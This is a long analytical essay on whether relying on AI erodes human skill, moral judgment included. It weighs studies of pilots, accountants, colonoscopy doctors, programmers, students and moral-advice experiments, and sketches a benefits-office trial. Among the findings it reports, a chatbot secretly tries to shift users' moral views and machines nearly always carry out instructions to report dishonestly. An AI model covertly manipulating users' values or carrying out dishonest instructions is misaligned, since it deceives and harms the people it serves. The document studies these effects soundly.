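Sparrow and Hatherley distinguish three levels at which medicine can lose a skill to technology. A doctor can get out of practice, a new doctor can fail to learn the skill at all, and the profession as a whole can lose it if nobody remembers how to do the task.

All of this could happen in a benefits office, where the remedy depends on how far the loss has gone. While experienced officers still recognise exceptional cases, they can teach newcomers and help rusty colleagues. If they all retire without teaching anyone, the office has to rebuild the skill from written decisions and from other professions. Sparrow and Hatherley expect the first generation to work with AI to lose less than later ones. A study of experienced staff soon after an office adopts AI could therefore find no decline and miss a serious problem among people who join later.

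Institutional deskilling is an organisation's loss of the ability to act well, regardless of what its members can still do individually. Hovd argues that a new technology could change what soldiers' institution can do, and therefore what they would need in order to act ethically within it, even if their personal traits stayed the same.

### What a study has to measure

To show moral deskilling, researchers have to measure how well people handle both exceptional and ordinary cases, because an officer who grants every claim would get a perfect score on exceptional cases alone. It would help to choose cases on which nearly everyone agrees after reading the whole file, because officials often disagree about the rest. Researchers should also record separately what each person noticed, what they thought was right and what they decided, since moral skill covers only the first two.

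People must take the test without the machine, and with real authority, enough time and responsibility for the result. Asking them whether their judgment has declined is a poor substitute, because someone who no longer notices exceptional cases may not notice the decline either. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers on the harms of digital technology. Only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

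Researchers must also show that a low score reflects a decline. For experienced staff, they would need to test the same people before the machine is introduced and again later, on cases of similar difficulty, and compare them with colleagues who kept deciding for themselves. Greengrass warns that people probably get the most help from AI on their hardest cases, so heavy users may do worse simply because their cases were harder. Newcomers have no earlier score, so researchers would have to compare those who trained with the machine with those who trained without it, after the same time in the job. An office's average score is not enough in either case, because it can fall when skilled people retire, even if nobody who stays has got worse.

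Finally, researchers need to check which mistakes people make and how long the mistakes last. Moral deskilling is the best explanation if people who worked with the machine have fallen behind the comparison group, don't recover as soon as they stop using it, and make mistakes they did not learn from the machine.

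## Evidence from pilots, doctors, accountants, programmers and students

According to premise 2 of the deskilling argument, a skill decays, or never forms, without practice. Researchers have tested this on pilots, accountants, doctors looking for growths in the bowel, programmers, and students solving school mathematics problems. None of these studies measured moral judgment, and nearly all concern tasks with checkable results.

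### Pilots

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that experienced operators who spend long enough monitoring an automated industrial plant may become inexperienced ones. Computers had taken over processes that people used to control by hand, and operators were left with whatever designers couldn't automate, which was mostly watching the computer and taking over if it failed. Taking over required more skill than ordinary running because something unusual had gone wrong, and operators had to do it after a long time away from the controls.

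Bainbridge also saw that operators of the early automated plants had an advantage later generations would lack, because they had learned the process by controlling it manually. She argued from existing research on skill and did not run an experiment.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' performance and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew. Most of the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step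 and recognising that an instrument had failed.

Performance on these thinking tasks was related to how often pilots' minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they stay mentally involved while the automation flies. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots it is hard to know whether mind-wandering caused the problems. The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map.

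Hand-flying skills may also decay. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, concluded that automation erodes airline pilots' fine control of the aircraft. Casner and colleagues had found manual control mostly intact, so it remains unclear how much of it pilots lose.

### Accountants

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, studied accountants who had used automated accounting software for more than a decade. The software was conventional, not AI. When the accountants had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* in Scientific American.

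This 2018 study is unusual because it shows what happened when an employer took the system away after years of ordinary use. But it covers one group of accountants, and nobody had tested them before the software arrived. It is also easier to show that someone has forgotten a procedure than that their judgment has declined. An accountant who can't remember the steps knows it and can look them up, whereas a pilot who doesn't recognise a failed instrument has no reason to check.

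### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

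In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy, and from then on it was active on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for 27.6 years on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise.

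*Brainrot* (2026), a paper that presents deskilling as an overlooked risk of AI, describes the examinations as randomly assigned. This is misleading, because randomisation only decided which patients got AI after the centres had introduced it. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% comes from comparing one season with the next, and other things changed between them.

One large change was that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. It isn't clear that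 the doctors were busier overall, since the extra patients may have taken the place of screening patients, but the patients may well have differed from those seen before.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this a major concern. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. They could adjust only roughly for why patients had come, because they didn't know the reason for more than a third of them. Detection can vary a lot with the reason. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Norwegian clinics found larger polyps about twice as often in patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer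 as in patients with symptoms. In the Polish data, the detection rate fell in every referral group, including the unknown one, but none of those falls was statistically significant on its own.

Zhou also points out that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. A quicker inspection finds fewer adenomas. If the doctors were hurrying, it could have been because they had got used to AI catching what they missed, or because of something unrelated to AI, such as a long waiting list.

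When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. This is the result that fits least well with deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device increased detection by about 20% in relative terms, and a similar increase here would have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. They suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already been deskilled. A simpler explanation is that the patients who came in early 2022 had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the fall in the unaided rate was not caused by any change in the doctors.

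Critics have also made too much of the lack of a significant fall in two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports their objection that this is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But the number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, in line with the fall in the detection rate. The drop missed statistical significance because the number varies so much from patient to patient. Advanced growths were found about as often as before (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), but there were only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a moderate decline. They may also be easier to spot than small ones.

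The size of the fall varied widely among doctors and centres. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. At the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, regardless of any new equipment.

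### Whether the Polish doctors lost a skill or changed a habit

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have become less able to find adenomas. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may instead have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which would be a lapse of effort rather than a loss of skill. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was helping them, as though they were waiting for the machine to mark something.

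van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, they argue, people practise that part less and attend to something else. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame for growths and more on making sure the camera sees every fold of the bowel. They don't consider this harmful as long as doctors can still manage when the AI fails or misleads them. It is a reasonable idea, but the Polish study offers no sign of the compensating improvement, and doctors who had put the effort into seeing more of the bowel should presumably have found more adenomas.

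The Polish doctors worked with the machine on some days and without it on others, so the study can't show whether a few weeks of unaided work would have restored their old detection rates. It should have if they had only picked up a bad habit. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and said researchers still had to establish whether the effect was real.

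### Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues ran a study that could show recovery. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on this one. The measure, slightly different from the Polish study's, was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

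The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. The rates for the seven less experienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first. Neither group had clearly lost or gained any skill. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

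The Norwegian result is reassuring, but less so than it first appears. Three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse, and the results are statistically consistent with a real fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no difference to their detection rate while they had it. If that was because they took little notice of it, they kept practising their own skills throughout and had no reason to lose them.

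The results for the less experienced doctors are hard to interpret because these doctors were still learning. Their examinations in the last phase came on average about 17 months after those in the first, so they should have improved. Their performance stayed level, which could mean that AI did no harm or that it cancelled out some of the progress they would otherwise have made. The trial had no comparison group of beginners who never used AI, which would be needed to settle this. Some of these doctors also did very few examinations in the final phase, one of them only 14.

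The Norwegian study may also have missed a loss because it didn't count polyps under 5 mm. AI mostly helps doctors find small adenomas, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Doctors who had become less watchful might miss the small ones first.

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed got better even when working without it, and the others showed no significant change.

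*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal but notes that the study covered one hospital, excluded beginners and involved people who had developed the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, a problem they also had with their own less experienced group.

Critics also note that in the Japanese data, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas than those using it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The critics suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, patients with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI, despite the matching. Either way, the dispute is about how well doctors do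 with AI switched on, and the finding doesn't show that they had lost any skill.

The Polish study is some evidence that experienced doctors who are used to having AI do worse on days without it. There is no good evidence yet that they stay worse. Sánchez, who searched the medical literature in July and August 2026, also concludes that existing studies don't establish how large such effects are or how long they last.

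### Programmers and students who had help while learning

Failure to learn a skill is easier to test than the loss of an established one, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI and don't have to wait years for an effect.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. According to *Scientific American*, the AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. *Brainrot* reports that using AI did not make them significantly more efficient. The engineers who learned least were those who used the assistant passively.

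The trial had one task and one quiz, with about 26 people in each group. The engineers produced working code without understanding it, but they hadn't lost anything they already knew. Working without understanding would be a serious matter if they went on to learn most of their trade that way, but the trial didn't follow them afterward.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems either alone or with a chatbot that had the correct answers and would give one if they typed "answer?". The chatbot users then lost access to it without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

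| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, to make sure that everyone left could do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this test without being able to do fractions, so the control group shrank by about a quarter while the AI group lost hardly anyone. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took without help before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved fell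 from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

A gap of 6 points after a quarter of an hour is still notable. That is too little time to forget how to do fractions, so the gap can't be the decay of an old skill. Some of it presumably comes from the practice that the AI group missed, and some may be reluctance, because solving fractions by hand feels like more of a chore just after a machine has done it instantly. Participants also knew that their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to keep trying. People at work, whose mistakes have consequences, might make more effort.

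The experiments also can't show how much learning people are losing in ordinary life. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that AI usage data cover enormous numbers of users but don't show what they could do without AI, while controlled studies measure this in far fewer people.

### Tools that give answers and tools that guide

The effect of AI on people's skills seems to depend a good deal on what the AI does for them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Some had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version built to tutor them with hints instead of answers, and some had only their books and notes. Both kinds of AI raised students' marks during practice. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower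 than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

Liu and colleagues are more cautious, saying the tutor partially mitigated the harm. Besides giving hints instead of answers, the tutor had the solution to each problem and notes on common mistakes, both supplied by teachers. The ordinary chatbot had neither and often got the mathematics wrong, so some students may have learned less because they copied wrong answers.

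*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that AI which holds back answers can prevent losses in later unaided performance, but that researchers have yet to show that its users end up better than people who practised without AI. Students who used the tutor got much more right during practice than those with books and notes, but did no better in the exam.

Choosing to ask for hints may also help. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of people with the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or explanations and 77% for the control group. The three groups had performed similarly in the initial test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were just worse at fractions. But people who had the chatbot and said they hadn't used it did best, at 89%. The control group had no chatbot,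 so not using one can't explain why these people did better. They were probably more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

### Workers who learned from the machine

The best evidence against deskilling comes from a customer-support company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 support workers as the company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats with customers. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The gains went mainly to less experienced and less skilled workers, while the best workers became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

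When the assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, and the benefit was larger for those who had used it longer. They had apparently learned something from its suggestions.

The company did not assign the assistant at random, outages were uncommon, and a worker can finish a chat quickly without solving the customer's problem well. But the study is larger than any of the experiments on students or programmers and covers months of real work, so it deserves at least as much weight as they do.

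Support workers might learn from an AI, even though people solving fractions don't, for two reasons. The system had picked up patterns from the conversations of the company's most successful workers, so a newcomer was in effect watching a skilled colleague at work. The newcomer also had to read each suggestion, decide whether it suited the customer, and deal with the customer's reply, whereas people in the fractions experiments could just copy down a number.

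Higher output with AI doesn't show that people have learned anything. *Brainrot* describes a trial of almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group consultants in which those with AI did better on data science tasks, but a consultant who had learned nothing might have produced the same work. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), an experiment using a board game, people who played better with AI help tended to play worse without it. People who had used AI also rated their success in the unaided games more highly than people who had never had it, though they did not reliably play better. Employers can't rely on their staff's output or self-assessments to find out whether the staff are learning.

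### What predicts a loss

People are most likely to lose the part of a task that the machine does for them, so someone can look competent overall while lacking an essential skill. Casner's pilots still handled the controls well but had trouble working out where they were. The colonoscopy system only marks possible growths, leaving the doctor to steer the camera and decide what to remove, so any loss would probably show up in the doctor's own searching. It also matters whether the machine draws attention to something or recommends what to do about it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Poulidis and colleagues, who found that the effects of AI help on chess players depended on this difference.

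The length of time people use a machine probably matters too, though the evidence is poor. The accountants had more than ten years to forget their routine tasks, the Polish doctors had about three months, and the fractions experiments lasted fifteen minutes. The tasks differ so much that comparing these durations reveals little about how fast a skill decays. None of the studies gave similar people AI for different lengths of time and then tested them without it. More time with the machine can also help, as it did for the support workers.

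A better-supported predictor is whether people think for themselves before they see the answer. Wu and colleagues had 124 people solve puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone in the first and last phases, but some could buy help in the middle phase. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and cost the participant a small part of their bonus. Between the first and last phases, the group without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for the group that could buy expensive help and 1.32 for the group that could buy cheap help.

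Those differences are in the expected order, but they are weak. The difference between the groups with cheap help and no help isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, and all three groups were equally accurate in the final phase. The group that had cheap help earlier was only slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group that had none.

Wu and colleagues found a clearer pattern in timing. People who worked on a puzzle for longer before asking for help improved more, and the number of times they asked made no difference once the researchers accounted for this time. Someone who struggles with a puzzle and then asks for three positions may therefore learn more than someone who asks for one immediately. Similarly, in the board game experiment, people who explained their reasoning to the AI on at least 40% of their turns later did better without it than people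 who had never had AI.

The weakness in both findings is that participants chose how hard to think. People who like puzzles will spend longer on them, and would probably have improved more under any conditions. Researchers could address this by randomly requiring some people to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. The study of Turkish students comes closest to this because Bastani and colleagues decided who got hints and who got answers, but the two versions of the chatbot also differed in accuracy.

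Records from competitive programmers suggest that the same use of AI can affect people differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a pattern in their practice records that might indicate AI use. Users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly, except for those who had made the rosters of elite contests. Among people who joined in the AI era and reached the main university contest, where AI is banned, those who had moved further towards the pattern tended to do better. The suggested explanation is that programmers who let AI replace their practice don't qualify, so the ones who reach the contest are those who used it to practise more effectively. If so, a profession that tests applicants without AI would see little deskilling among its members, because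 people who had failed to learn wouldn't get in.

Newcomers may be the most inclined to rely on AI. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. Those early in their careers relied on it most and often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors inspected the bowel themselves and used the AI as a check, while most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using it. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common these habits are. But if they are typical, studies of senior staff will miss much of the problem, because they will leave out the doctors who rely on AI while still learning the skill.

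## What has been tested on moral judgment itself

Researchers have tested how doctors, accountants and students perform when machines are taken away, but hardly anyone has done the same for moral judgment. In their review of the harms of digital technology, Žnidarič and colleagues give moral deskilling two paragraphs and describe the literature on it as mostly conceptual and narrative. The one classroom experiment they cite there found a modest link between AI and students' development, but it did not directly test moral skill. They collected 937 papers and looked only for harms, so they would probably have noticed if many people had measured moral deskilling. However, they ran their initial searches between July 2024 and August 2025, and most of the relevant experiments are newer.

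Some writers treat the loss as established anyway. The medical article *Deskilling dilemma* warns that clinicians who rely too much on technology may stop recognising when an AI's suggestion conflicts with a patient's interests. That could well happen, but it is a prediction rather than a finding.

### Following a machine's moral advice

Most experiments on AI and moral judgment test whether people follow advice from AI. An early one, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), found that ChatGPT could sway people on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. It analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was. Excluding the rest probably makes the effect look larger than it was, since people who paid no attention to the advice could hardly have followed it.

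In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas that people might face in real life. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. In the first of three experiments, 189 people in the UK read advice on six such dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. A language model wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no difference to the size of this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

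In the second experiment, 490 people first tried a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated it badly, but when it later gave sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, they moved towards that advice about as much as people who had used the helpful version.

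In the third experiment, 663 people responded to a dilemma, read a recommendation to take the selfish option, and answered again. The recommendation came with good reasons, absurd reasons (for example, that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold cheaply), or no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma. People who got no reasons moved 7 points towards the selfish option, while those who got absurd reasons moved 7 points away from it. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none, though the published averages imply that people who got them moved about 10 points towards the selfish option, so the reasons may have helped a little.

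Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, checking only for obvious signs that something is wrong. This is a fair reading, with two reservations. The neutral restatement repeated the higher price, which participants might have taken as a reason, and no group in the third experiment answered twice without any advice. The experiments show that people deferred but don't show that they lost skill, because participants had the advice in front of them when they gave their final answers and nobody tested how they would judge a new dilemma alone.

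People's own reports are a poor guide to whether they defer to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, participants often said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following its advice blindly. But most participants in the third laptop experiment also said the chatbot had not affected their answers.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that a supposed AI influenced people's moral judgments about as much as human actors did when it gave reasons, but less when it didn't. The study adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. Its 165 participants answered 18 dilemmas, either alone or after hearing someone else's answers, which went against common moral norms on 12 of the dilemmas. Some heard these answers from actors on a video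 call. Others heard them from a recorded robotic voice that they took for an AI, either with a sentence or two of justification or with none.

Participants said one thing aloud and wrote down another in 56% of answers after hearing the actors, but in under 3% with the AI. Venerina and colleagues take this to mean that the AI's reasoning had changed people's minds. It could equally mean that people feel no need to agree with a recording out of politeness.

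Their measure of conformity is also confusing. They scored how far each person's answers were from reference answers, and counted a small distance as conformity. But they say the reference answers came from the control group, which nobody had influenced. If so, a small distance would mean that the participant had resisted. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of influence. It provides no evidence about lost skill because nobody tested the participants again without the voice.

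### Opinions that stay changed

Advice might do more lasting harm if it still affects people's judgment after it stops. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their minds, and four with one that kept to non-moral conversation. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

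Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings it had tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although only 26 people had given any rating low enough to count. These results support saying that the effect lasted, but not Teng and colleagues' description of it as growing stronger over the two weeks, because the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction.

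The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The control scenarios can't rule out this drift as an explanation, because their average rating was already near the middle, at about 5.5. Teng and colleagues report that separate analyses did rule it out.

The follow-up took place without the chatbot, so it comes closer to an unaided test than anything in the advice experiments. But it tested people's opinions about scenarios they had already discussed. Someone who now rates favouritism 6.8 instead of 7.5 has changed their mind slightly, perhaps rightly, but can still see what is wrong with promoting the relative. The change shows that the chatbot had a lasting influence. If the chatbot's view was mistaken, the result resembles that of the invented-disease experiment, where volunteers kept making an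 AI's errors after it was gone.

### Cheating through a machine

People may also behave worse when they delegate, whether or not their judgment changes. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. People earned more for reporting higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

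Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they specified which number to report for each roll, and about 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the machine on. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

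The 15% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest. But the drop from 95% to 75% is hard to dismiss, since both groups had to decide exactly what number to report. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from a lie without seeing themselves as liars.

This is a change in conduct, and ignorance of what honesty required can't explain it, because participants came from the same pool and almost all of them were honest when they reported for themselves. The effect may not be specific to machines either. People who wrote their instructions in ordinary language were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask another person. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the machines nearly always did as instructed.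 To test for lasting damage, researchers would have to let people delegate for months and then see whether they still reported their own rolls honestly.

### The missing unaided test

No published study seems to have let a machine take over people's moral decisions for a while and then measured how well they judged without it. Researchers in nursing and medicine already measure moral sensitivity, roughly the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral question, but so far they have mostly studied other things. *Influences of Digital Literacy and Moral Sensitivity on Artificial Intelligence Ethics Awareness* found that nursing students with more moral sensitivity were more aware of AI ethics, but this doesn't show whether using AI reduces either. In *Integrating large language models into medical undergraduate laboratory course*, medical students chose whether to use a language model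 in an exercise with a bioethical side, so any difference between users and non-users could come from who chose to use it.

Research on teaching ethics is more useful, because it bears on whether practice builds moral skill. *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity* describes a trial in which nursing students who interviewed people playing patients and then got feedback gained more moral sensitivity than students who analysed written cases. In another trial, videos followed by group discussion and case analysis made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for premise 2, but both trials used questionnaires, and students who say they are sensitive to moral problems may still miss them.

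Qi (2026) used a better test in *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students*. The study involved 240 students in 16 classes in Zhengzhou, China, and half of the classes took a four-week course on information ethics. Under supervision, students wrote about six scenarios, such as handing in an essay that an AI had secretly drafted. They identified the ethical issue, judged what was right and said what they would do. Two raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which group a student was in, and their scores agreed closely (about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement).

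The course raised scores by 0.35 points, of which 0.23 remained four weeks later. Scores in the other classes did not change over the same two months, even though students there also used AI for their studies. This is weak evidence against deskilling, because the AI was not making moral decisions for them and the trial had no comparison group without AI. Repeating the same six scenarios may also have hidden a small decline. Still, Qi's trial shows that researchers can score written moral judgments consistently.

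### From technical skill to moral skill

For now, the case that moral skill decays without practice depends on an inference from the studies of technical skill. The usual argument for this inference is that both kinds of skill come from dealing with particular cases. *From data to meaning*, an essay on nursing, follows Aristotle in holding that practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what to do in particular circumstances, comes from practice and cannot be taught as a protocol. This restates premise 2 more than it supports it. The essay's example is Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate. But the guidelines had reduced her authority, and her resignation suggests that her judgment was intact.

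A better argument is that both kinds of skill depend on attention. A doctor has to notice a growth in the bowel, and a caseworker the letter explaining why a claimant has £14,000 in the bank. If doctors search less carefully once they are used to a machine marking growths, caseworkers who are used to a machine picking out the relevant facts may also read less carefully.

The first of several reasons for caution is that moral judgment has no agreed scoring standard. Qi's raters agreed because they shared a rubric based on published AI ethics guidelines, but two people can apply a bad rubric consistently. The lack of a standard also makes it harder to learn from experience, and a caseworker who learned little from years of practice has less skill to lose by stopping.

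Moral performance also depends on motive, so it can collapse while skill stays the same, as the die-roll experiments showed. When pilots navigate badly, it is reasonable to suspect lost skill, because they still want to arrive. A fall in good moral decisions is therefore weaker evidence of deskilling than a fall in detected growths. Delegation might also gradually weaken people's motives, and studies of technical skill would not show this.

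People also practise moral judgment outside work, whereas few airline pilots fly airliners in their free time. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that decision-makers who hand over technical work could develop humanistic skills in its place, provided they concentrate on virtue and judgment. It also raises the concern that a machine may always take over the same narrow task, and offers no sure remedy. In a benefits office, that task could easily be the first reading of the file, when an officer would find the letter.

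The technical studies make it fairly likely that a caseworker who stops reading files will get worse at spotting what is unusual in them. They provide much less evidence that she would judge the case badly once someone pointed out the letter, and very little that she would care less about being fair.

### A study that would test it directly

Researchers could work with a benefits agency that is about to introduce software to decide claims. Agencies can rarely change every office at once, so the offices that go first could be chosen by lottery. Suppose 30 offices take part, each with ten experienced officers. In half of them, the software would settle most claims outright for a year while the officers did other work. The officers would not review proposals from the software, because reviewing might preserve some of their skill. In the other offices, officers would keep deciding claims themselves.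 Newcomers who joined during the year would be compared separately.

Before the software arrives and again at the end of the year, every experienced officer would decide 200 invented files over two weeks, without the software and with full authority to make exceptions. Newcomers would take only the second test, after the same length of time in the job. The files would include:

- 12 exceptional cases, like the man whose £14,000 is an insurance payout for his burnt kitchen
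- 12 lookalikes in which the rule should stand, such as a man with £14,000 and a letter about a kitchen he would like to buy
- 12 files with a purely technical fault, such as an impossible date of birth
- 164 ordinary claims.

The technical faults are there to separate moral skill from general carefulness. Officers who miss the dates as often as the letters have probably just become worse readers. If they catch the dates but miss the letters, the loss is more specifically moral.

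A panel of claimants, experienced officers and appeal judges would read every exceptional case and lookalike in advance, and the researchers would keep only those on which at least nine in ten panelists agreed. Such agreement wouldn't prove the panel right. The cases could also still be hard, because someone skimming a long file can miss the letter that makes the answer obvious.

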